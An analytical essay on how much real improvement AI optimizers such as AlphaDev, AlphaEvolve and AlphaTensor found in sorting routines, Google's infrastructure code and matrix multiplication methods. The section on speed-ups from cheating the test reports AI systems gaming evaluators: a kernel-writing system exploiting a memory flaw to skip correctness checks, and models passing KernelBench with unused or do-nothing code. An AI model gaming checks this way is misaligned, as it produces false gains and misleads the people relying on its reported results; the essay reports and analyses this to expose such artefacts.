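Gains in aircraft parts are diluted in a similar way. Machines build a tow-steered composite wing by laying strips of carbon fibre along curved paths, so an optimizer can line up the fibres with the loads at each point. One such design cut structural weight by 10% but fuel use by only 0.4%, or about 0.04% of the fuel for each 1% off the structure. That ratio isn't a share of a total, as f is, because weight and fuel are different quantities, but the effect on the customer is much the same.

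### What the 70% was measured against

Before AlphaDev, libc++ sorted three items with plain "if" statements, which compilers usually turned into branches. Faster methods were already public. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had shown that branchless sorting networks made quicksort significantly faster when used to sort its smallest pieces.

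For four items, AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the human network, and in Justine's translation the new library code is an ordinary network of five compare-and-swap steps. It still took 64% less time than the old library code on the Intel processor, 57% less on the ARM and 70% less on the AMD. All of that gain came from the older technique of replacing branches. Most of the 70% reduction for five items probably did too, although that routine also uses AlphaDev's shortcut.

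The libc++ routines were not mature designs, even though millions of people used them. Researchers had studied sorting for decades, but nobody had applied their findings to this code for more than ten years. The Nature paper's benchmark of 18, 28 and 46 instructions is a much stronger baseline, and AlphaDev improved on it far less.

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, timed AlphaDev's three-item routine against ordinary handwritten C++. The compiler turned one of their handwritten versions into 18 instructions, with the same mix of moves, comparisons and conditional moves as the standard network. That version sorted the test lists in 6.6 milliseconds, and AlphaDev's 17 instructions took 6.7. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that removing the extra instruction saved little or no time. Ullrich and Hack attribute this to the way modern processors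 carry out a plain copy between registers, mostly by relabelling them, which takes very little time.

Cassio Neri, an independent researcher, also tested plain C++. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), he reports that a simple routine for sorting three items ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and processor. He doesn't claim to have invented the routine, since other programmers had very likely written it before.

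Critics also claimed that AlphaDev's shortcut was already known, or that a general language model could find it. The second claim is plausible but doesn't prove much. Asking a model to shorten an 18-instruction program tells it where to look, whereas AlphaDev started without a program.

### Checking every short program

Ullrich and Hack, at Saarland University, replaced learning with an exhaustive search. Their program builds routines one instruction at a time, as AlphaDev does, but tracks what each unfinished routine does to every ordering of the items (six orderings for three different items, 24 for four). If two unfinished routines have the same effect on all the orderings, the search keeps only one. It also drops a routine that has overwritten an item without keeping a copy, or that has too few instructions left to sort even one of the orderings. None of these rules can remove all of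 the shortest correct routines.

The search works only in registers, so its counts exclude loads and stores. For three items, it found 5,602 routines of 11 instructions and none shorter. Adding the six loads and stores gives 17, the length of AlphaDev's routine. The DeepMind team had reached the same conclusion with a brute-force search that took more than three days. For four items, Ullrich and Hack proved that no routine of 19 instructions works, a computation that took two weeks on a notebook computer. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with loads and stores, the same length as the standard network.

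Sorting three or four items is a rare case where researchers know the exact headroom. Among routines that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, the human design for three items could be shortened by one of its 18 instructions, or 5.6%, and the one for four items could not be shortened. For five items, AlphaDev removed four of 46 instructions, but Ullrich and Hack did not prove a minimum length.

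Length is a poor predictor of speed even among the shortest routines. The 5,602 three-item routines took between 5.8 and 10.9 milliseconds on the same test, depending on which instructions they used and in what order. The fastest took 13% less time than AlphaDev's. Picking the best of thousands of timings favours lucky measurements, so the real difference may be smaller. Inside quicksort, the best routine's advantage over AlphaDev's was only 3.6%.

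Finding one short routine took much less time than finding them all. With an extra rule that risks losing some solutions, the search took 0.1 seconds for three items, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. AlphaDev had taken about 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 17.5 hours on Google's specialized hardware. The later method had an advantage, because Ullrich and Hack knew what lengths to aim for and designed their rules for sorting. Still, the DeepMind team had also found that a conventional random search, started from a near-optimal program, matched AlphaDev's instruction counts on three, four and five items with less computing.

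Finding this headroom therefore didn't require a learned optimizer. People had probably missed the shortcut because it saved only one instruction, which takes almost no time to run. The case for learning is stronger on tasks with branches. There, the conventional search failed when it started from nothing, and it produced slower routines than AlphaDev even when it started from a good routine. AlphaDev also found a decoder for Google's compact number format that took a third of the human version's time. Ullrich and Hack did not attempt either kind of task.

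### Faster routines from other instructions

A proof that a program is as short as possible holds only for the instructions the search may use. Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program for sorting three items is shorter than 17 instructions, but did not state this restriction. Neri responded with a 14-instruction routine that contains a loop and a 15-instruction routine without branches. The branchless routine records the comparison results as a small number and uses it to look up each item's position in a table.

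mimicry, a software company, used a similar idea. The method in mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023) works out each item's final position and then moves all the items at once. The company's engineers chose the approach, and its software searched for efficient instructions to carry it out. With vector instructions, which process several numbers together, sorting four items took 12 instructions and 1.09 nanoseconds on average. AlphaDev's routine took 2.62 and the original library code 11.00.

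These are the company's own measurements, and Ullrich and Hack found a smaller advantage. In their tests, mimicry's four-item routine took 15% less time than AlphaDev's when run alone, but slightly more time inside quicksort. Its three-item routine was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone.

Ullrich and Hack also tried instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two values. An ordinary sorting network built from these took 9% less time for three items than the fastest of all the shortest conditional-move routines. For five items, it took 18% less time than the best conditional-move routine they had found. Searching for better programs with the new instructions increased the savings to 21% and 28%. For three items, changing the instructions saved almost as much time as the search that followed, and for five it saved more.

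The largest gain in Justine's tests came from changing the whole sorting method. A quicksort with the new small routines sorted 255 megabytes a second on Justine's computer. Removing those routines and using insertion sort for the short pieces raised this to 275. Google's vectorized quicksort, which people had designed before AlphaDev, reached 1,155, more than four times as fast.

### The routines since 2023

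LLVM has kept AlphaDev's contribution while changing the code around it. Klauser (2024) reworked the main sorting function in libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, in a change titled "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit". Developers withdrew the change because it seemed to slow down sorting of small inputs, then restored it in October 2024 because it also fixed an earlier slowdown. LLVM's source code from January 2025 still used AlphaDev's shortcut for sorting three items, and so did an online copy of libc++ in May 2026.

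Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, tested AlphaDev's routines in other sorting programs. Merge sort, which sorts two halves of a list separately and then combines them, ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on most of their tests when it used the routines for six to eight items. Quicksort on random data ran at most about 25% faster, and usually its speed barely changed.

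Aly and colleagues used a weak merge sort baseline that kept dividing the list until every piece had a single item. Almost any good small routine would have improved it, and they did not test ordinary sorting networks or insertion sort in place of AlphaDev's routines. Their result confirms that small routines can matter a great deal when a program uses them for every short piece, but it can't show how much AlphaDev's removal of instructions contributed.

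## Language-model search on production software and circuits

Nobody had improved the sorting routines in libc++ for more than a decade, so even old techniques made them much faster. Google DeepMind has since used AlphaEvolve, its language-model system for improving programs, on software that Google runs at very large scale. The reported gains range from less than 1% to tenfold. Large gains often come from new or neglected code, and small ones from code that people had already tuned, but several of AlphaEvolve's results don't fit this pattern.

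### How AlphaEvolve rewrites a program

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly takes programs from its database, asks language models to modify them and keeps the versions that score well. The user first marks the parts of a program that may change. Each prompt contains one parent program to improve and several others that did well, along with their scores, and the user can add background such as equations or research papers. The model returns edits that each quote a piece of the parent's code and give a replacement. The evaluator runs easy tests first so that it can reject faulty programs with little computation.

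Two of Google's Gemini models shared the work in 2025. The faster one produced many ideas, and the larger one made occasional, better suggestions.

A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve uses ideas from two older methods to keep its programs varied. One method divides the programs into "islands" that evolve largely separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, where the kinds might differ in length or complexity.

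AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single program. The team tested the parts of the system on two mathematical problems and got significantly worse results when they gave the model the same starting program every time, removed the background information from the prompt, or used only a small model.

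Setting up the search takes human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. It also found that the starting program is typically naive, and in its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks customers for code that works but still needs optimizing. A huge improvement over the starting program can therefore mean very little, so the useful baseline is whatever people were using before.

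### Four results inside Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors, and they are stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking the machines that could run a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalize imbalance between c and m. A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of each resource. It scores −9 if the job would use 10% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, because many processors would be left with little memory.

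The search started from Borg's existing rule and tested candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres. The team then checked the best candidate on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and deployed it. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of all computing resources, measured across the company's machines.

The second result concerns a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and a rule chooses the tile size for each shape of matrix. AlphaEvolve's rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves 18.7% of the kernel's time, so by Amdahl's law the kernel took about 5% of training time. (If the company meant 23% less time, the share is slightly over 4%.)

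Engineers could already choose tiles by timing many sizes for each matrix shape and keeping the fastest. This timing interrupts their work whenever the shapes change, so a rule that works for every shape is more convenient. The paper compares the new rule only with the old rule, so some of the 23% may be speed that engineers knew how to get but had given up for convenience.

In the third result, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for attention, a central calculation in language models, in one model running on graphics processors (GPUs). The kernel that computes attention became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs became 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%. Novikov and colleagues call the original code "already highly optimized", but a compiler had done that optimizing. Engineers rarely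 edit such code by hand, so people had probably put very little work into it, although they had worked hard on the attention method itself.

Novikov and colleagues describe the fourth baseline, an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, in almost the same words. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from it. The synthesis tools, which later turn the circuit description into logic gates, independently found the same improvement. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this, but the company's announcement doesn't mention it. The finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve, although finding a simplification earlier can still help designers.

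Later statements are more enthusiastic. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) credits the system with more efficient arithmetic circuits. In 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a counterintuitive circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs. Neither gives a figure for area or power, so readers cannot tell whether these circuits improved on what standard tools would have produced.

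### The gains sorted by baseline

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, adds results from other parts of Google and from customers. The table below combines these results with those from 2025. Every figure is the company's or a customer's own claim. The third column gives the fraction by which AlphaEvolve reduced the baseline's time, error or other quantity being minimized.

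| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Share saved | Description of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | 10 times lower error | 90% | "Conventionally optimized" |
| Schrödinger's machine-learned models of molecular forces | About 4 times as fast | 75% | None |
| Training of a large model at Klarna | Twice as fast | 50% | None |
| Attention kernel | 32% faster | 24% | Compiler output |
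| Storage rules in Google's Spanner database | 20% less write amplification | 20% | Existing rules |
| Gemini matrix kernel | 23% faster | 19% | Expert-designed rule |
| Routing at FM Logistic | 10.4% better | 10% | "Heavily optimized" |
| Storage space taken up by software | Almost 9% less | 9% | None |
| Borg scheduling | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered | 0.7% of the whole | Rule in production |

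(The cache policy that took two days instead of months is missing because that is a saving in effort.)

The order roughly fits the guess. The largest gain was in quantum circuits for what the company calls first-of-a-kind experiments, so nobody can have refined them for long. AlphaEvolve also made a large improvement, which doesn't fit the table's units, to a Google neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids. The network had found a feasible solution in only 14% of cases, so it was plainly not mature, and AlphaEvolve raised that share to over 88%. The smallest gain in the table was in a scheduling rule that Google was using in all its data centres.

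The 0.7% is small largely because it is a share of Google's total computing resources. A scheduling rule can only recover resources that would otherwise be stranded. If the old rule stranded 5% of the total, the new one recovered 14% of the stranded resources. If it stranded 1%, the new one recovered 70%. Google has not published how much the old rule stranded, so the 0.7% doesn't show how good that rule was. Similarly, the improvement to the Gemini kernel was 23% of the kernel's speed but only 1% of Gemini's training time, and the smaller figure isn't evidence that the old tiling rule was well tuned.

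The descriptions are also too vague to sort by. FM Logistic says its new routes save over 15,000 km a year. If that is 10.4% of the distance, the old routes totalled roughly 145,000 km, about what one or two long-haul lorries cover in a year. Google DeepMind compares the task to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. After decades of work by specialists, programs for that problem can often prove that a route is the best possible or very close to it. A 10.4% gain over one of those programs would be very surprising. More likely, FM Logistic's task had conditions that standard programs don't handle, or its earlier routes were less optimized than the description suggests.

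The 20% reduction in Spanner's write amplification may have slowed reads. Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit that users ask it to write. It exceeds one because the database repeatedly merges and rewrites its files to keep them in order. Merging less often reduces writes but usually slows reads, since each search has to look through more files. The update doesn't report read speed, so it's unclear whether the reduction involved this tradeoff.

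### One program and two baselines

Computing the same product of two matrices in different ways shows the effect of the baseline more clearly, because the whole history of the code is known. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that software, algorithms and chip architecture are now the most promising places to look for faster computing, since transistors can't get much smaller. One of their examples is a simple program that multiplies two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, which people then speed up by hand. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, goes through the steps:

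| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed-up over the version before | Share of the processor's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | Under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered and compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 21 | 0.3% |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Work divided recursively into smaller blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 12.6% |
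| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

The peak is the most arithmetic the processor could do in a second if nothing ever held it up.

The last version is 53,292 times as fast as the first. Intel's MKL, a library that specialists have tuned for the company's own processors, took 0.41 seconds on the same test, so the hand-tuned program was only about 5% faster. Even that small lead came from the way Schardl timed the programs. The first multiplication in a run is slower than later ones, and when he repeated the operation, MKL took only about 0.30 seconds, which made it faster than the hand-tuned program.

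Performance engineers already knew the techniques used in all of these steps. A search that achieved the same 53,292-fold gain would have demonstrated a valuable ability to do their job, but it would not have found anything the profession had missed.

The last column shows the remaining headroom better than any of the speed-ups do. A program running at 41.7% of peak can become at most 2.4 times as fast on that machine if it does the same arithmetic. Google's figures would be much easier to interpret if the company had published the percentage of peak for its kernels.

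### A 52-fold speed-up of training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger gain than any in Google's list of speed-ups. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

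In a footnote, Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and says not to read it as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison with the human researcher is more useful. If the figures are right, the model's program takes 92% less time than the one the researcher produced in most of a working day, so the researcher left at least that much headroom. But Schardl's table shows that one well-known technique after another can greatly speed up a naive program. Nobody has reported how far a team of specialists would get on Anthropic's task in a month, or how close the 52-fold version comes to the processor's peak.

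The results from successive models also show a weakness in the guess that a small gain means a well-tuned baseline, since a weak optimizer can produce one too. Someone who had seen only the 2025 result could have concluded that about two-thirds of the running time was removable, but the 2026 result on the same task shows that at least 98% was.

### Speed-ups that came from cheating the test

A large reported speedup can come from a bug rather than from neglected code. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its chips. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. When other people ran the kernels, one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed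 up model training*, and a researcher at OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the code.

According to Sakana's explanation in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a flaw in how the evaluator used memory. In a number of cases, the flaw let it avoid the correctness check, and a kernel can be extremely fast if it doesn't have to produce the right answer. Sakana apologized, strengthened the evaluator and began revising its paper and results, as a copy of its statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* shows.

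The problem is common. KernelBench is a benchmark that tests how well language models write GPU kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several ways models have passed the benchmark's tests without doing the task. Some called an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel. Some wrote a kernel and never used it. Others submitted code that did nothing, and passed because the evaluator read the answer from memory that already held a correct result.

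Search makes such failures more likely because it runs the evaluator thousands of times and keeps whatever scores best. It will probably find even a rare flaw in the evaluator, and a program that exploits it then outscores every legitimate one and is used to generate later programs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies this in thousands of runs by three leading models on GPU kernels and other algorithms. The researchers also score the resulting code on realistic tasks that the models never see, to detect when a better score in the search comes with no real improvement.

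Comparing a reported speedup with the processor's peak speed is an easy way to catch the worst errors. If a library routine already runs at 40% of peak, nothing that does the same arithmetic can be more than 2.5 times as fast, so a hundredfold speedup must be an error.

AlphaEvolve's results inside Google are better protected against false gains than Sakana's were. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and changing the tile size doesn't change what the matrix kernel calculates, so a bad candidate in either case could waste time but not give a wrong answer. The team tested the tiling rule on matrix shapes kept out of the search. Human experts confirmed that the final attention code was correct for every possible input, and TPU designers checked the circuit. The 2025 gains are therefore unlikely to be artefacts, although outsiders can't measure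 them. The 2026 update includes very little about how AlphaEvolve's customers checked their results.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Other groups have reproduced the method more successfully than the engineering results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that also evolves programs with language models. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, which is good evidence that the approach works without Google's models or computers. However, the benchmarks are published test problems, and only Google can rerun the comparison on Borg or Gemini's training code.

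Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the engineering gains impressive but wrote that Google had released too little information for him to evaluate them. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he asked how much human time and computing each result took and how many settings the team tried, for failures as well as successes.

Google DeepMind describes its 2026 list as a collection of AlphaEvolve's most significant results, so it can't show how large a typical gain is. Failed attempts matter most for estimating headroom. If AlphaEvolve ran for weeks on twenty well-tuned kernels and improved two of them, the other eighteen would be some of the best available evidence that tuned code has little room left for improvement.

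KernelBench doesn't measure headroom in expert-tuned code either. In it, models try to replace PyTorch operations with faster kernels, but PyTorch's operations have to handle many different workloads. Beating them on one task is easier than beating a kernel that an expert has spent months tuning for that task. A test of headroom would need expert-tuned kernels as baselines, and a record of who tuned them and for how long.

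### New chips and untuned code

Tuned code can also lose its advantage when the hardware changes. Schardl repeated the matrix experiment on a newer Intel machine with 48 cores and more than five times the peak performance. The version that left vector instructions to the compiler fell from 23.5% of peak on the old machine to less than 4% on the new one, even after he told the compiler to use the chip's widest vectors. Writing the vector instructions by hand made the program 16 times as fast and brought it to 58% of peak.

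The old hand-tuned program held up better, but it still took about 0.12 seconds on the new machine (25% of peak), compared with 0.052 seconds for the rewritten version. The same code that had rivalled Intel's library on the old machine therefore had at least 57% headroom on the new one. The running time of Intel's own library varied almost as much, taking about 0.11 seconds with one method of dividing the work among the cores and 0.06 with another.

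The best design can depend on details of the chip. Schardl tried a version that loaded data from the nearest cache half as often, by rearranging values already inside the processor. It was slower, at 0.063 seconds, because only one unit in each core could do the rearranging. Later Intel chips have a second unit that can do some of it, so this version may be the faster one on those chips.

New workloads have a similar effect. The best tile sizes for Gemini's kernel depend on the shapes of its matrices, which change as researchers change the model. Novikov and colleagues cite faster tuning for new hardware as one reason to automate the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* involves both a new workload and new hardware. It runs computations on encrypted data, without decrypting it, on chips that Google built for neural networks. Probably very few people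 have tuned code for that combination.

An optimizer that retunes code in days could therefore keep finding sizeable gains as long as companies introduce new chips and models. Human engineers could find many of these gains too, as Schardl did, but they may not have time to retune every kernel before the next chip arrives.

These gains recur, but they don't compound as repeated improvements to a single design would. Between Schardl's two machines, the time for the best hand-tuned program fell from 0.39 to 0.052 seconds, a factor of 7.5. The second machine's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of about 5.4, and running closer to that peak accounts for only 1.4. The new program runs at 58% of peak, so further tuning could make it at most 1.7 times as fast, unless someone finds a way to multiply the matrices with less arithmetic.

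## Matrix multiplication and what a count of operations measures

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with less arithmetic. People have tried to improve on it ever since, both by hand and with programs, usually by reducing the number of multiplications. Headroom is unusually easy to measure here because anyone can check a claimed record with algebra, and mathematicians have proved how low the number can go for the smallest matrices. But the number of multiplications is only a rough guide to running time, so a new record may not make any program faster.

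### Strassen's seven products

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications. Each of the four entries of the result C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method needs only seven products, listed here as in Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*:

| Products | Entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
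| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For example, m₃ + m₅ is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave c₁₂. The method saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions instead of four.

This is not worthwhile for single numbers, but the entries can also be blocks of numbers. To multiply two matrices 1,024 wide, a program can cut each into four blocks 512 wide and treat the blocks as entries. It then computes seven products of 512-wide matrices, splitting each in the same way until it reaches single numbers. After ten levels it has done 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications, while the ordinary method needs 8¹⁰, or about 1,074 million. Saving one multiplication in eight at each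 level therefore saves 74% overall.

In general, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for matrices of width n, and Strassen's takes n to the power log₂7, or about 2.807.

### Tensor rank

Other methods of this type also multiply weighted sums of A's entries by weighted sums of B's, then compute each entry of C as a weighted sum of the products. The weights are fixed numbers such as 1, −1 or ½, and multiplying by them doesn't count as a product. The tensor rank of a matrix format is the smallest number of products any such method can use.

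Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 products, where the ordinary method takes 64. If a method for m×m matrices uses r products (its rank), applying it recursively to n×n matrices takes n^(log r/log m) multiplications, so for a given m, a lower rank gives a lower exponent.

Theorists ignore the additions because they don't affect the exponent. "Multiplications are everything," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021). Adding two blocks takes work proportional to the number of entries in them, and multiplying them takes much more once they are large.

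### AlphaTensor's game

DeepMind turned the search for better methods into a game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022). The paper represents multiplying matrices A and B to get C as a tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell corresponds to one entry from each matrix, and it contains a 1 if the product of the entries from A and B contributes to the entry of C. For 4×4 matrices the grid has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, and 64 of them contain a 1.

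Each move chooses weights for the entries of A, B and C, which together define one product and its contribution to the result. The program subtracts that contribution from the grid. When every cell is zero, the moves together form a correct multiplication method, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications. If each weight can be any whole number from −2 to 2, the 4×4 game has about 10³³ possible moves at each turn. AlphaTensor learned to play the game by combining reinforcement learning with tree search, as AlphaDev later did for sorting routines.

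AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, it reduced the record from 98 to 96. It also found methods for ordinary numbers, such as one that multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

The team then also rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed. It searched for ways to multiply 8,192-wide matrices, split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and on Google's TPU v2. DeepMind reported that these methods were 10–20% faster than the usual algorithm on the same chips. They also ran faster than Strassen's method, although they used the same number of block multiplications (49) and more additions, because the compiler could combine their additions more efficiently.

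Cutting 64 block multiplications to 49 could make the calculation at most 31% faster. The additions and other overheads therefore used up between a third and two-thirds of the possible gain.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method for 4x4 matrices gives wrong answers outside arithmetic modulo 2, so for ordinary numbers the count to improve on was still 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which used language models to evolve the code of a numerical search, found a method with 48 multiplications that used complex numbers as weights. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that someone had already announced a similar result.

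Saving one multiplication in 49 reduces the count by 2%. The saving compounds with each level of recursion, reaching 10% after five levels and 19% after ten. Ten levels require matrices 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) wide, with more than a trillion entries each. The exponent in the operation count falls from 2.807 to 2.792.

Complex weights are a serious drawback for matrices of real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed them by using a symmetry of matrix multiplication. For any invertible matrices P, Q and R,

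(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹.

A method can therefore work on transformed versions of A and B and convert the answer back. This changes the weights but not the number of products, and the right transformation made all the weights rational. Some weights have even denominators, so this version works in most number systems but not modulo 2.

Announcements of the 48 often omitted a condition. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

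a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The identity replaces the two products on the left with one product and two corrections. The program can reuse the corrections because a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₁b₂ only on a column of B. Each entry of the 4×4 result needs two of the new products, so all 16 entries need 32. The corrections add eight for A and eight for B, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46. But the identity assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers and usually false of matrices. These methods therefore can't multiply the blocks of a larger matrix, so their savings can't compound through recursion as those of Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can.

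AlphaEvolve's method doesn't have the lowest exponent among small methods either, although it broke a 56-year-old record for one format. Twelve years earlier, in 2013, A. V. Smirnov published a method, found by numerical optimization, that multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications instead of 54. Combining it with versions for the other two orientations gives a recursive method for 54×54 matrices with 40³ multiplications and a lower exponent, 2.774.

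### Searching without learning

A week after AlphaTensor set a record for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz claimed to have reduced the number of multiplications from 96 to 95, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI*. They used a flip graph, in which each point is a correct method and each connection is a small change that keeps it correct.

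Suppose a method includes the products L·M and L·N, which share a factor. The program can replace L·M with L·(M + N) and correct for the extra L·N by changing how the answer uses the second product. This change, called a flip, leaves the number of products the same. After many random flips, two products may share a factor and also contribute to the answer in the same proportions. The program can then merge them, eliminating one multiplication. If it gets stuck, it can add a product and continue.

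Flip-graph search needs no training and runs fast. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) reports over a billion steps a second on one Nvidia H200, and reduces the record for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245. Flip-graph searches also hold the records modulo 2 for 5×5 and 6×6. For 5×5 matrices of ordinary numbers, a flip-graph search found a method with 93 multiplications before AlphaEvolve, which matched that count but did not improve on it. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) combines flips with ways of building large methods from small ones. It improves the best known count for 207 of 680 formats up to 16×16, and brings the number of known methods with a lower exponent than Strassen's to 52.

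Even so, flip-graph searches had missed AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, probably for two reasons. Many of these searches work modulo 2 and then convert their results to ordinary numbers, so they can't find a method that has no version modulo 2. Flips also need two products that share a factor, and *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition (2026)* shows that the rational version of the method has no such pair, so flips alone can't reach or leave it.

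### How many multiplications could still go

The search for a 4×4 method with 47 multiplications over the complex numbers is still open. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists it as an unsolved problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. Proven lower bounds give the most that any search could gain:

| Format and weights | Best known | Proven minimum | Headroom |
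|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 7 | None |
| 3×3, whole-number weights | 23 | 23 | None |
| 3×3, fractions allowed | 23 | 19, or 21 by a new claim | At most 17%, or 9% |
| 4×4, fractions allowed | 48 | 34 | At most 29% |

Within two years of Strassen's discovery, Winograd proved that multiplying two 2×2 matrices requires at least seven multiplications (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Strassen's first published method therefore already used the fewest multiplications possible.

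In 1976, Julian Laderman found a method for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, and nobody has found one with 22. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) reports a proof that 22 is impossible modulo 2. Up to symmetry, about 75 million sets of 22 left-hand factors meet the necessary conditions, and a computer search found that none can be completed into a valid method. Tomar checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean, which makes an error unlikely even though the paper is only weeks old.

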